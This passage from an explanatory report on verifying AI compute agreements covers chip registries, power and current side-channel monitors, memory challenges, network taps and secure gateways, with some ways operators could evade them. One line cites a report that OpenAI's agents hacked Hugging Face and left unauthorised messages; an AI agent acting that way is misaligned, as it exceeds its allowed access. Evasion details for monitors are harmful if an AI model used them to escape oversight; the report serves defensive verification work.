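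Fifty similar sites working together could do it in one month. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, which splits a run across several data centres, to make such combinations practical, so they think the verifier may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. The verifier should add up the unexplained hours across all of a prover's sites before deciding that the gap at any one site is harmless.

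### Less intrusive alternatives

The smallest step beyond occasional identity checks is to make them more frequent. Suppose a modified copy displaces M from an accelerator for one hour a day, and at 100 random moments during the month the verifier challenges the accelerator to prove that it holds M. The chance that at least one challenge occurs while the copy is running is 1 − (23/24)¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. Such challenges would extend identification to undeclared runs without exposing the content of any job, but no suitable challenge exists yet. An accelerator running a weather simulation would also fail, since it has no reason to hold M, and the verifier would need another way to check that work.

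Another option is to restrict where the weights are kept. The prover keeps every copy in a few secured places, either disconnected from outside networks or behind a boundary where the verifier can check all traffic. Harack and colleagues also describe a system that encrypts newly trained weights with one key from each party, so that the prover cannot use the model until the verifier has finished its checks and released its key. These controls address copying directly, but they must begin before any copy exists elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights inside one data centre and monitoring it closely. This reduces the number of places that need comprehensive verification but does not remove the need for it.

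Developers might instead build models that resist fine-tuning. Harack and colleagues report some success in early research but see two drawbacks. A model that resisted all fine-tuning would block evaluators, who sometimes fine-tune a model to reveal hidden abilities, and users, who may need to fine-tune one to correct a safety flaw.

Another approach is to limit how chips connect. In a "fixed set", each chip has fast links only to a small, permanent group of others. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a very slow link to the outside. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large volumes of corrections to its weights, while a chip that answers questions sends out only text. The slow link therefore obstructs large training runs but lets ordinary inference continue.

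The outside link might have to be as slow as 1 megabit per second to make the largest runs about 100 times harder, according to calculations by Scher and Thiergart that Harack and colleagues cite. At four bytes per token, such a link could carry about 30,000 tokens a second. Loading a one-terabyte model through it would take 93 days, so the operator would need a separate, supervised way to load models.

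This method is attractive because the verifier inspects the wiring and monitors it for changes, but learns nothing else about what the prover computes. Harack and colleagues warn that such blunt limits also obstruct legitimate work and probably cannot enforce a complete ban. For example, they would slow down a weather simulation spread over thousands of accelerators as well as the forbidden training. Finer controls would interfere less with permitted work but would require more information from the prover. Fixed sets also wouldn't enforce the rule at the example site, because the prover could fine-tune and run a modified copy of M within a single set.

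Powering hardware down leaves the least to verify, because a chip without electricity computes nothing. Harack and colleagues mention shutting down or destroying part of a country's computing capacity, but set this aside because it would badly damage the country's AI industry. Shutting down hardware is more practical on a small scale. The prover at the example site could switch off the 100 accelerators whose hours it cannot explain, and the verifier would only have to confirm that they stayed off. The site would lose 1 per cent of its capacity. But the verifier would still not know whether the prover had described the other 99 per cent truthfully.

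### Keeping escalation proportionate

A critic could still object that comprehensive verification gives the verifier too much power. A verifier might use a technical fault as a pretext for collecting secrets, or a regulator might single out a company it dislikes. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as an example of why it is dangerous to escalate on ambiguous technical evidence.

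Defenders of escalation can reply that it need not happen everywhere at once. An agreement could start with the newest chips or a single site, and allow each party a limited number of exempt sites or workloads. It could also limit the period under review, or let a neutral third party carry out the early inspections. Harack and colleagues suggest that the prover commit to its records immediately and reveal them after a delay, which the parties could shorten as they gain confidence. However, the delay might let a false record go undetected for longer.

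The agreement should also define which events justify further investigation. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, chips need regular licence renewals to run at full speed, and a late request could prompt a physical inspection. They add that AI chips often break down, so losing contact with a chip is not reliable evidence of tampering. An agreed trigger should therefore lead only to a limited investigation at first. A cap on unexplained alarms would make it harder for the verifier to invent reasons for access.

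Triggers that depend on identification may miss the violation that most needs a wider check, because a modified copy running on supposedly idle accelerators causes no mismatch in any declared job. Some audits must therefore take place at random or on a fixed schedule. The prover must also start committing to records before any suspicion arises, because the verifier cannot later recover data that nobody captured, but the parties can safely postpone opening those records.

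The prover should not choose the review period alone. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The agents had left their first unauthorised message on 12 May.

### A decision table

Comprehensive verification is justified when the rule covers every run, the unexplained computation is enough to break it, no cruder measure would suffice, and the reduction in risk is worth the intrusion. In the meantime, the verifier can use the answers about weights, hardware and testing to judge how far to rely on identification. If the rule concerns safeguards or use, the verifier must examine job records even if it doesn't need to account for all computation at the site.

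| Question | Identification or a blunter measure may be enough | Reason to escalate | Example site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover every run? | It covers only named jobs or one service | It forbids something anywhere on the hardware | Every run |
| Does it concern the model or its use? | The model alone | Safeguards or uses, which require job records | Model and filter |
| Can the prover copy or change the weights unseen? | No, a third party controls every usable copy | Yes | Yes |
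| Does the verifier trust the hardware behind the evidence? | Yes, including its physical security | No, so it needs evidence from outside the chip | Not if the parties are rival states |
| Could the model behave differently under test? | Tests reliably predict its behaviour in service | Possibly, so the verifier must examine real use | Unknown |
| How much undeclared computation would matter? | More than the unexplained total across all sites | No more than that total | 72,000 chip-hours unexplained; 5,760 could run one copy |
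| Would a blunter measure close the gap? | Yes, for example fixed sets for a limit on large training runs | No | No, a copy fits inside one fixed set |
| Is the reduction in risk worth the cost and exposure? | No, so accept the gap or change the rule | Yes, in stages by site, period and trigger | For the parties to judge |

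## Accounting for every chip and every hour of use

A verifier that checks all computation must first make sure that the prover has listed every chip and every job. It has to count the prover's chips, look for any held elsewhere, and then show that the declared work accounts for all the computation the known chips could have done.

### Listing the chips

A chip registry records where each accelerator is and who owns it. New chips are fairly easy to register because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging used for AI accelerators, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An agreement could require inspectors to track each chip from the factory to the rack, and could halt production at any factory whose chips they could not track.

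Scher and Thiergart propose that owners declare chips that have already left the factory, and that inspectors then visit to count them and install cameras to show whether any leave. Inspectors need not check every chip. If 100 of the 10,000 registered accelerators at the example site were missing, an inspector who looked for 300 chosen at random from the registry would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This check only covers registered chips, so inspectors must search the building for unregistered ones. They also need proof that scrapped chips were destroyed, because otherwise a prover could report a working chip as broken and move it.

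A chip could instead prove its location by answering servers at known places around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. This requires no visit and reveals only the chip's rough position. But anyone who extracts the chip's private key can answer in its place from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

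A registry started today would also start out incomplete. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain at most roughly a million chips, 100 times as many as the example site. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking only for large facilities.

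### Searching for hidden sites

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many small sites work as one. A search is still useful for finding chips that disappeared before tracking began. Its chance of success depends mainly on the size of the site, which *How to Catch a GPU* measures in equivalents of the H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip.

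| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | Satellite images | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Usually enough, if nobody hides the site | Load stands out, but factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar ones |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Unreliable | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are this large |
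| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | Nothing distinctive to see | Similar to millions of commercial customers |

Analysts look for buildings with more cooling equipment than their size would suggest. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but may have an array of cooling towers. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. In one published study, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

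Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but a state can close its airspace to them. Obtaining electricity records requires the utility's cooperation, and the records would not show a site that generates its own power. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

The rule at the example site forbids computation on a much smaller scale. Eight accelerators running a modified copy of M would fit in a cupboard, and no satellite could find them. For a rule this strict, the verifier must rely on the chip registry and on people who know about the violation.

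### Evidence from people

Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence are three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. All three can provide evidence about hidden sites as well as known ones, and none depends on new technology.

Whistleblower programmes are the closest to being ready, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each insider has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent with 100 insiders and about 10 per cent with ten. These figures assume that insiders decide independently, but a state would choose loyal staff and could threaten them all. Baker and colleagues therefore consider how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

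Inspectors can also interview staff and compare their accounts for inconsistencies. This works only if some accomplices lie badly. Better lie detectors might help, but a government could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the prover's consent. However, other parties to the agreement will find the results harder to check, particularly if the agency will not disclose how it got them. Inspectors can use a credible tip from any of these sources to decide where to look, but the absence of tips is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

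### Adding up the operations

Once the verifier knows which chips exist, it can compare what they could have done with what the prover says they did. The simplest account is in chip-hours. At the example site, it left 72,000 of 7.2 million unexplained. But an accelerator can run a hidden job alongside a declared one, and both would fall within the same declared hour. To allow for this, the verifier must count operations, the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform:

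operations = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

Assume that each accelerator has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the declared jobs used 40 per cent of it. Over 30 days, the site performed

10,000 × 2,592,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the prover could have achieved 50 per cent, the site could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The difference of about 2.6 × 10²⁴ could be hidden work or just inefficient software.

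At 50 per cent utilisation, the hidden 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations would take 1.44 million chip-hours, 20 times the 72,000 that the prover could not explain. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above limits of between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, and the hidden work would exceed the lowest limit. To reduce the uncertainty about utilisation to the equivalent of 72,000 chip-hours, the verifier would have to know the achievable utilisation to within half a percentage point.

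That figure depends on the job. Reading a prompt keeps an accelerator's arithmetic units busy, but generating text mostly involves waiting for data from memory, so an honest operator serving a model may have low utilisation. The peak rate also depends on the number format, so the account has to specify it. NVIDIA's A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit numbers. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload and cluster as an unsolved problem.

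### Duplicated operations

Scher and Thiergart warn that it is not simple to show that too little computing capacity remains for a violation, and they point to work by Baker and colleagues for progress. One complication is that training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. If the verifier counts only the operations that the algorithm requires, the capacity used for recalculation will appear unexplained. But if the verifier accepts recalculation as an explanation without checking, the prover can pass off hidden work as recalculation.

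If an operator declares one job twice, re-running either entry gives the right answer, so both pass. But the chips may have done the work only once and spent the rest of the time on something else.

Baker and colleagues outline ways to account for computation when operations are duplicated. In their version, the verifier first confirms that declared jobs are accurate, for instance by reproducing them, and then checks that the jobs' computation adds up to a total estimated from physical sensors. The comparison works only if both totals count the operations the chips executed, including repeats. Each job's declaration must also give its time and set of chips, so the verifier can check whether a repeated entry corresponds to a second run.

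### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply might seem to provide an independent total. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation such a meter would miss. They start from the relation

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead.

The verifier knows only the energy. On an A100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, the researchers measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. The same declared job might therefore honestly use a certain amount of energy or almost twice as much, and hidden work can fit into the difference. Hidden 8-bit operations can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules. Let h be the utilisation of the declared work. The hidden work that the meter cannot exclude, as a fraction of the machine's capacity in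 the declared format, is then the smaller of

h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − h).

The first expression is the energy limit, and its 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second is the time limit. Hidden work can run only when declared work isn't running, but it can run twice as fast by using 8-bit arithmetic. The worst case is 1.16, when h is 0.42. The meter then cannot rule out that the machine performed more hidden operations than it could have done by working on declared jobs the whole time.

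This bound assumes that every uncertainty favours the prover at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues experimented with pairs of runs that used equal energy and hid up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true maximum for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16. If the worst-case formula applied to the example site, 40 per cent utilisation would allow about 2.9 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, 11 times the gap in the previous calculation. This is only a rough extrapolation because the researchers measured single chips and have no version of the bound for a whole facility.

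The verifier can lower the bound to 0.34 by re-running the declared jobs and measuring the energy they need, but only if it also knows how fast the prover's chips were running. Nobody yet has a practical way to measure that speed, and without it the bound stays at about 1. The bound falls further, to 0.059, if the verifier can also assume that the hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads that the researchers measured and that the chip never drops to its lowest idle power. Even then, a site the size of the example could hide about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

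### Recognising work by its electrical current

A sensor may be more useful for identifying the kind of work a chip is doing than for measuring the amount. One approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data. It relies heavily on a brief, distinctive drop in current during the optimiser update, when the program changes the weights at the end of each training step.

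They also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. It caught the fourth, a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, in 48 to 88 per cent of samples. A rule that detects the dip in current raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, a penalty that a prover would incur even if it went undetected.

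Kimpson tried the reverse approach on the same type of chip. The detector is trained only on recordings of declared work and flags anything that looks different, so the verifier doesn't have to anticipate how the prover might cheat. The detector is an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. Unusual recordings tend to end up alone after only a few splits, which gives them a high score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold to flag 5 per cent of a separate set of recordings of declared work.

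The study covers 23.4 hours of current from one GPU, with three declared activities: reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson tested five types of disguise for prohibited training:

- time-sharing, in which training and inference take turns
- co-location, in which both run side by side
- jitter in the timing of training steps
- padding
- a cap on power.

The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained a complete training step, including those with each type of disguise.

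Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor over a separate day of recordings, raising an alarm when at least three of five windows were flagged. The monitor detected all 188 usable episodes of training hidden by time-sharing, which lasted from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes. For 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the training started. For the rest, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. Over 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one alarm.

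The results are strong, but the test was narrow. The model had 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector or include diluted low-rank adaptation. Time-sharing was the only disguise in the continuous test. Frontier training uses many chips together, and Kimpson did not examine whether one probe could monitor several chips.

Kimpson didn't test prohibited inference, which is a serious gap for the example site. A lightly modified copy of M performs the same sequence of operations as M on slightly different numbers, so its current would probably look like that of declared text generation. The method might catch the prover fine-tuning M on site, but there is no evidence that it could catch the prover running a copy modified elsewhere.

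An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI jobs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. The prover at the example site would therefore have to declare its weather simulations and let the verifier record them. A classifier can also mislabel unfamiliar work. When Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's improved classifier from their data, it labelled every window of prompt reading as training.

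Measuring current at every GPU requires many probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores whether one meter for a whole data centre could detect the regular rhythm of training steps. Its power traces come from a mathematical model, so the paper does not show that the method works at a real facility.

### When the reference recordings are wrong

Kimpson's detector is only as good as its reference recordings of declared work. The detector learns what is normal from some of these recordings, and the others are used to set the alarm threshold. The prover runs the chips while both sets are recorded, so it may leave something out or run something it should not.

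A verifier would notice some omissions from the reference at once. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt reading out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time.

Other mistakes produce no warning. When idle time was missing from the first set but present in the second, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Prohibited training in the reference recordings had a similar effect. When it made up about 5 per cent of the threshold recordings, the detector missed every window of the co-located run that was hardest to distinguish from declared work. When full fine-tuning made up 7 per cent of the first set, the detector no longer flagged full fine-tuning.

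The verifier can test for this by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. When the idle time was missing, the monitor flagged just 0.17 per cent of undisguised training, so a single test would have exposed the fault. But a monitor with a contaminated threshold flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training and still missed the disguised run. The test therefore has to use training that is as hard to recognise as whatever the prover might hide.

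Kimpson recommends making the reference recordings over several days, with the verifier as a witness. A short reference from one day flagged 29 per cent of honest text generation on other days. Witnessing is difficult because an inspector who watches the machine cannot see what its software is doing. Without an independent way to confirm what ran during the recording, the verifier must trust the prover.

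### False alarms at 10,000 chips

One alarm in 8.8 hours seems low for a single GPU. The table extrapolates this rate to the example site's 10,000 accelerators, with one probe on each. This assumes that every accelerator would have the same alarm rate as Kimpson's GPU, which nobody has tested.

| Basis for the rate | Alarms per chip-hour | Alarms at the site in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All declared work: one alarm in 8.8 hours | 0.11 | About 820,000 |
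| Idle chips, 95 per cent upper bound | 0.6 | About 4.3 million |
| Text generation, as observed | 0 | 0 |
| Text generation, 95 per cent upper bound | 6.3 | About 45 million |

The range is so wide because 8.35 of the 8.8 hours were idle time, which produced the only alarm, and less than half an hour was declared text generation. A data centre that serves a model is busy for most of the day, so the alarm rate during text generation matters most, but there is the least evidence for it.

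If inspectors could investigate ten alarms a day, they could handle one alarm per 24,000 chip-hours at the site. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor stays within this rate, a tester would need about 72,000 chip-hours of declared work without a false alarm, equivalent to running 100 GPUs for a month. The parties could tolerate a higher rate if they resolved most alarms automatically, for example by re-running the flagged jobs.

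### Challenging and wiping memory

To run a model, a chip must hold the model's weights in memory. The verifier can therefore test the claim that the 100 unexplained accelerators at the example site were idle by filling their memory with random data and then asking for the values at random positions, with a short deadline. Random data cannot be compressed, so a chip that also held a copy of M would have had to discard some of the random data.

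Suppose the copy takes up an eighth of the memory. Each query has a one in eight chance of asking for data the chip no longer has, so the chance that at least one of 40 queries does so is 1 − (7/8)⁴⁰, or 99.5 per cent. The deadline is meant to stop the chip from fetching the missing data from another machine, and network taps, which copy the traffic on its links, could reveal an attempt. The verifier must also make sure the chip cannot quickly regenerate the data from a short formula. Sending truly random data avoids this problem but takes longer. At 100 gigabytes for each accelerator, filling the whole site would take a million gigabytes.

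A busy chip is harder to test because most of its memory is in use. The verifier could fill the unused part with random data, leaving no room for a second model, and compare the rest with what the prover declared. Cankaya's design includes memory challenges as an optional, independent source of evidence. The prover would commit to this evidence by hash, as it does with job records.

A verified wipe applies the same idea to everything that stores data. The prover erases the machine, and the verifier confirms that nothing remains. If the verifier then monitors every connection, an unauthorised copy of M can return only through a monitored link or through work done on the machine itself. A wipe limits how long a hidden copy can survive and gives the verifier a known starting point for its records.

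*Memory Wipes*, written by samdorey and published by the engineering company Amodo Design, reports a first test of wiping memory on H200s. The main obstacle is slow disk writes, which mean that wiping a GB200, a newer NVIDIA system, would take about 24 hours. Without the disks, wiping one GB200 compute tray (a single server unit) would take an estimated 43 minutes.

If the example site used such trays and wiped them all at once, a 43-minute wipe would use about 7,200 chip-hours, or 0.1 per cent of the month's total. Wiping daily would use about 3 per cent. A single 24-hour wipe would use 240,000 chip-hours, more than three times the amount the prover originally could not explain. The prover would therefore want to leave the disks out of the wipe, but a copy of M could survive on them. To prevent that, the prover would have to remove or disconnect the disks, or keep them in separate machines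 behind a monitored link.

Proofs of erasure have a longer history on small devices, where they are meant to remove malicious software. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, made the first practical comparison of methods that need no secure hardware. They found these methods feasible, though slow devices could take several seconds, and no single method was best in every setting. An AI server has far more memory, spread over accelerators, processors, disks and network cards, and a hidden copy might survive in any component the wipe missed. Nobody has yet demonstrated a verified wipe of a full AI cluster whose operator was trying to keep some of the data.

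## Recording what the hardware did

After a verified wipe, the verifier needs a continuous record of the machines' work that the prover cannot rewrite and the verifier cannot read. Cankaya proposes recording the traffic on the cables around the machines and sending the verifier only hashes of it.

### One request, from arrival to record

Suppose a customer sends a question to M at the example site. The accelerators there stand in pods, groups of a few hundred with fast links among themselves. The verifier has drawn a perimeter around each pod, so a network tap copies the traffic on every link between the pod and the outside. Cankaya traces such a request step by step:

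1. The question enters the pod, the accelerators run M, and the answer leaves over the same link. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the link, such as administrators' logins, file transfers and other customers' requests.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small units into which networks divide data. It does not work out where the question begins or what any of the data means.
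3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so both parties receive and store the same hashes. Each party notes the arrival times itself. The tap sends no timestamps, because a malicious tap could hide information in their last digits.
4. The prover computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The prover stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce the traffic exactly, and writes a manifest, an index of what the traffic represents.

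Once the prover has committed to a hash of the record, it cannot change the record unnoticed. Deleting data does not help either, because a prover that cannot produce the data behind a hash fails the audit.

Cankaya wants the tap to be too simple to reprogram, because a simple device is easier to inspect and harder to attack. But its hashes do not line up with files or answers, so without a manifest the verifier could only pick a long stretch of hashes and hope it contained a complete file or answer. A public version of the manifest might label one run of hashes as an answer to a request and the next as a file download. A private version, which only the auditing environment receives, would add details such as the tokens. The verifier does not have to trust either version, because the audit checks selected entries against the traffic.

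The parties must also agree how many packets each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and two answers fill 120 and 70 packets. The first hash then covers all of one answer and 30 packets of the other, so the prover has to supply both answers if the verifier selects that hash. Covering more packets per hash means fewer hashes to store but more work per check. With one hash a month, the auditor would have to recompute the whole month's work to check it.

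A hash that covers very little text can reveal that text. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look for the match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip making 200 trillion guesses a second could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would also prevent this.

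Storage should be manageable. The researchers assume that each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens a second and that each token takes about 200 bytes, because streaming services wrap every token in a separate message. At those rates, the example site would send 4 gigabytes a second, or about 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) in 30 days. With one hash for every 100 packets, the hashes would take only about 17 terabytes. Compression and less wasteful wrapping could reduce the prover's share by orders of magnitude.

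### A gateway that neither party has to trust

The tap is in the prover's building, but the verifier relies on its hashes, so each party has reason to suspect the hardware. Inspection cannot rule out tampering. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a circuit by changing only the chemical impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed the Secure Gateway Device, which does not require both parties to trust the same processor.

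The gateway goes on the site's uplink, its connection to the outside world, just inside the point where the encryption of external traffic ends. If the prover also encrypts traffic within the site, the gateway hashes the encrypted data and the prover keeps the keys for later audits. The main components are:

- **Two random-number generators**, one from each party. Each commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two. The result is random as long as one party chose its number at random.
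- **An active warden**, which overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender can choose freely and releases packets on a fixed schedule.
- **A hash processor**, on which the verifier relies, which hashes the contents of the packets.
- **A timing warden**, which the prover controls. It sends the hashes on at regular intervals, so that the hash processor cannot signal to the verifier through small changes in timing or light.
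- **Optical splitters**, which divide the light in a fibre between two paths. They contain no electronics, and both parties can inspect them.

The splitters let the parties check each other. The prover gets a copy of the hashes and recomputes them. The hash processor gets a copy of what the timing warden forwards and compares it with what it sent. Both parties can check that the active warden used the agreed random numbers.

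The random numbers matter because ordinary network traffic has many places to hide a message. For instance, the sender normally picks each connection's port number. A client that switched between two ports could send one hidden bit with each request, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests a second. A fixed rule for choosing ports would prevent this, but predictable values in other fields would help attackers hijack connections. If one party chose the values, it could hide messages in them.

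The complete gateway exists only as a specification. The researchers simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data centre. Most of the parts have precedents. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden for 100-gigabit links from a reprogrammed network switch, and the German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. The combination is untested, and Cankaya lists unsolved details, including how, when two processors disagree, to raise an alarm that a hostile state cannot suppress.

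### Where to place the recorder

A recorder can go at the uplink, around a pod, at a server or inside a chip. Recorders closer to the chips capture more detail but must handle much more data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the speeds of the links in and around a server. The rates for the uplink and the pod follow from the token assumptions above and cover only the answers.

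| Location | What the record contains | Data rate | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site uplink | Requests, answers and files entering or leaving the site | About 4 GB/s at the example site | Lowest, with few links to monitor |
| Pod | The same for each pod, plus its traffic with other pods | About 0.1 GB/s for 250 accelerators | Moderate, with more taps and an unknown amount of other traffic |
| Server | Data that servers exchange, including parts of a training run | Up to 100 GB/s per network card | High, because delays slow the work and the prover may need new network cards |
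| Chip | Data that chips exchange, or the contents of their memory | 900 GB/s between H100s; about 3,000 GB/s to an H100's own memory | Highest, and usually requires redesigned hardware |

The unknown traffic could be substantial, and Cankaya's cost estimate for taps holds only if total traffic is no more than about 100 times the traffic of requests and answers. Pod taps also tie each job to a smaller group of machines, which makes it easier to compare the record with the chip-hours the prover declared.

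Neither an uplink tap nor a pod tap records a job that stays inside its perimeter and sends nothing out. Cankaya and colleagues accept this and aim to stop the prover from getting the results out. If a modified copy of M ran on the example site's 100 unexplained accelerators, the prover's staff would need to send it questions and receive answers. Those exchanges would appear in the hashed record, so the prover would have to disguise them as permitted work or bypass the taps. Someone could also carry data out of the building, so the design depends on guards and cameras too.

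### Why training is harder to record

During inference, the accelerators that share a model constantly exchange intermediate values. A pod can hold the whole model, so this heavy traffic stays inside the perimeter, and the data crossing it is mostly text. Text is compact, and an auditor can understand it.

A large training run may use many pods, which must exchange their corrections to the weights and save copies of the weights to storage. If a model has 100 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes, one set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. A 500-token answer is about 100 kilobytes, even if the format it is sent in adds a lot of unnecessary data.

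The verifier can enlarge the perimeter until it surrounds the whole training cluster. The corrections then stay inside, and the taps can remain on slower links, but the record no longer shows what each pod contributed. Alternatively, the verifier can tap the fast links. Cankaya expects such taps to record only random samples, because capturing everything would be too expensive. Simple optical splitters may not work there, because they divert some of the light and so weaken the signal. Amodo Design is investigating whether links carrying 53 to 112 billion symbols a second can tolerate the loss.

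Data from fast links are also harder to interpret. They consist of large arrays of numbers, and Petrie and Aarne note that a single accelerator in a distributed job may appear to be doing only ordinary matrix multiplication. To explain the numbers, the auditor needs a manifest of the job, including its input tokens, and a record of how data moved between the chips.

A larger perimeter would not reveal fine-tuning of M inside a single pod at the example site. The electrical-current sensors that Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson tested look more promising for detecting it.

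### Recording inside the chip

A chip could instead keep its own log. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that protect data while a program uses it, already provides part of this. The hardware can attest to the software it starts with and sign the data and code that a training job loads later. Baker and colleagues describe certificates that link a trained model to the code and data that produced it, or link an answer to the model and question that produced it.

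A signed log may be incomplete. Petrie and Aarne point out that confidential computing makes records harder to falsify but does not stop an operator from running other software that keeps no log. To prevent this, the chip would have to start only with approved logging software, and the prover must not be able to disable this requirement unnoticed. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA's early version of confidential computing covered only a single server, and NVIDIA did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

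*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would share a sealed enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that handles all data and instructions going in and out. The processor's design would be public so that rival states could examine it. Guarantee processors could combine their records from many chips into one signed claim, for example that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the actual number. The enclosure would erase the keys used to sign these claims if someone tampered with it.

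The guarantee processor could also hash snapshots of the chip's memory, taken at random moments. In an audit, the prover would have to produce memory contents that match the hashes, and the code and data that explain how the memory changed between snapshots. A modified copy of M could appear in a snapshot even if it never sent anything across a perimeter.

The main argument for recording inside the chip, as Baker and colleagues observe, is that every other method has to infer what the chip did from the outside, which leaves room for error and evasion. Taps are also of no use unless the traffic is unencrypted or the prover hands over the keys. The most thorough taps would have to cover all the links between chips, which Baker and colleagues think would also require new or modified hardware.

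The main objection to on-chip recording is that the same chip does the work and reports on it, so the doubts about attestation apply here too. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security features. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after a chip is made, so a serious flaw might mean replacing millions of chips. Taps, by contrast, can come from separate suppliers and be designed for security rather than speed.

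The enclosure is also difficult to build because it has to keep intruders out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably break into the best current enclosures, although nobody outside government seems to know what this would cost per device. They argue that an enclosure used only for verification just needs to show whether someone has opened it. An agreement that uses flexHEG to enforce rules would need enclosures that disable the chip before an intruder can bypass the controls.

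Enforcement also raises a political objection, since whoever sets the rules could shut down another party's chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several major states to approve each rule. They also say a version limited to verification would give states no new coercive power.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to their chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Replacing each server's network card with one that contains a guarantee processor could be faster, and the card could read the chips' memory through the server's internal links. But a component outside the chip is easier to disconnect or to feed false data.

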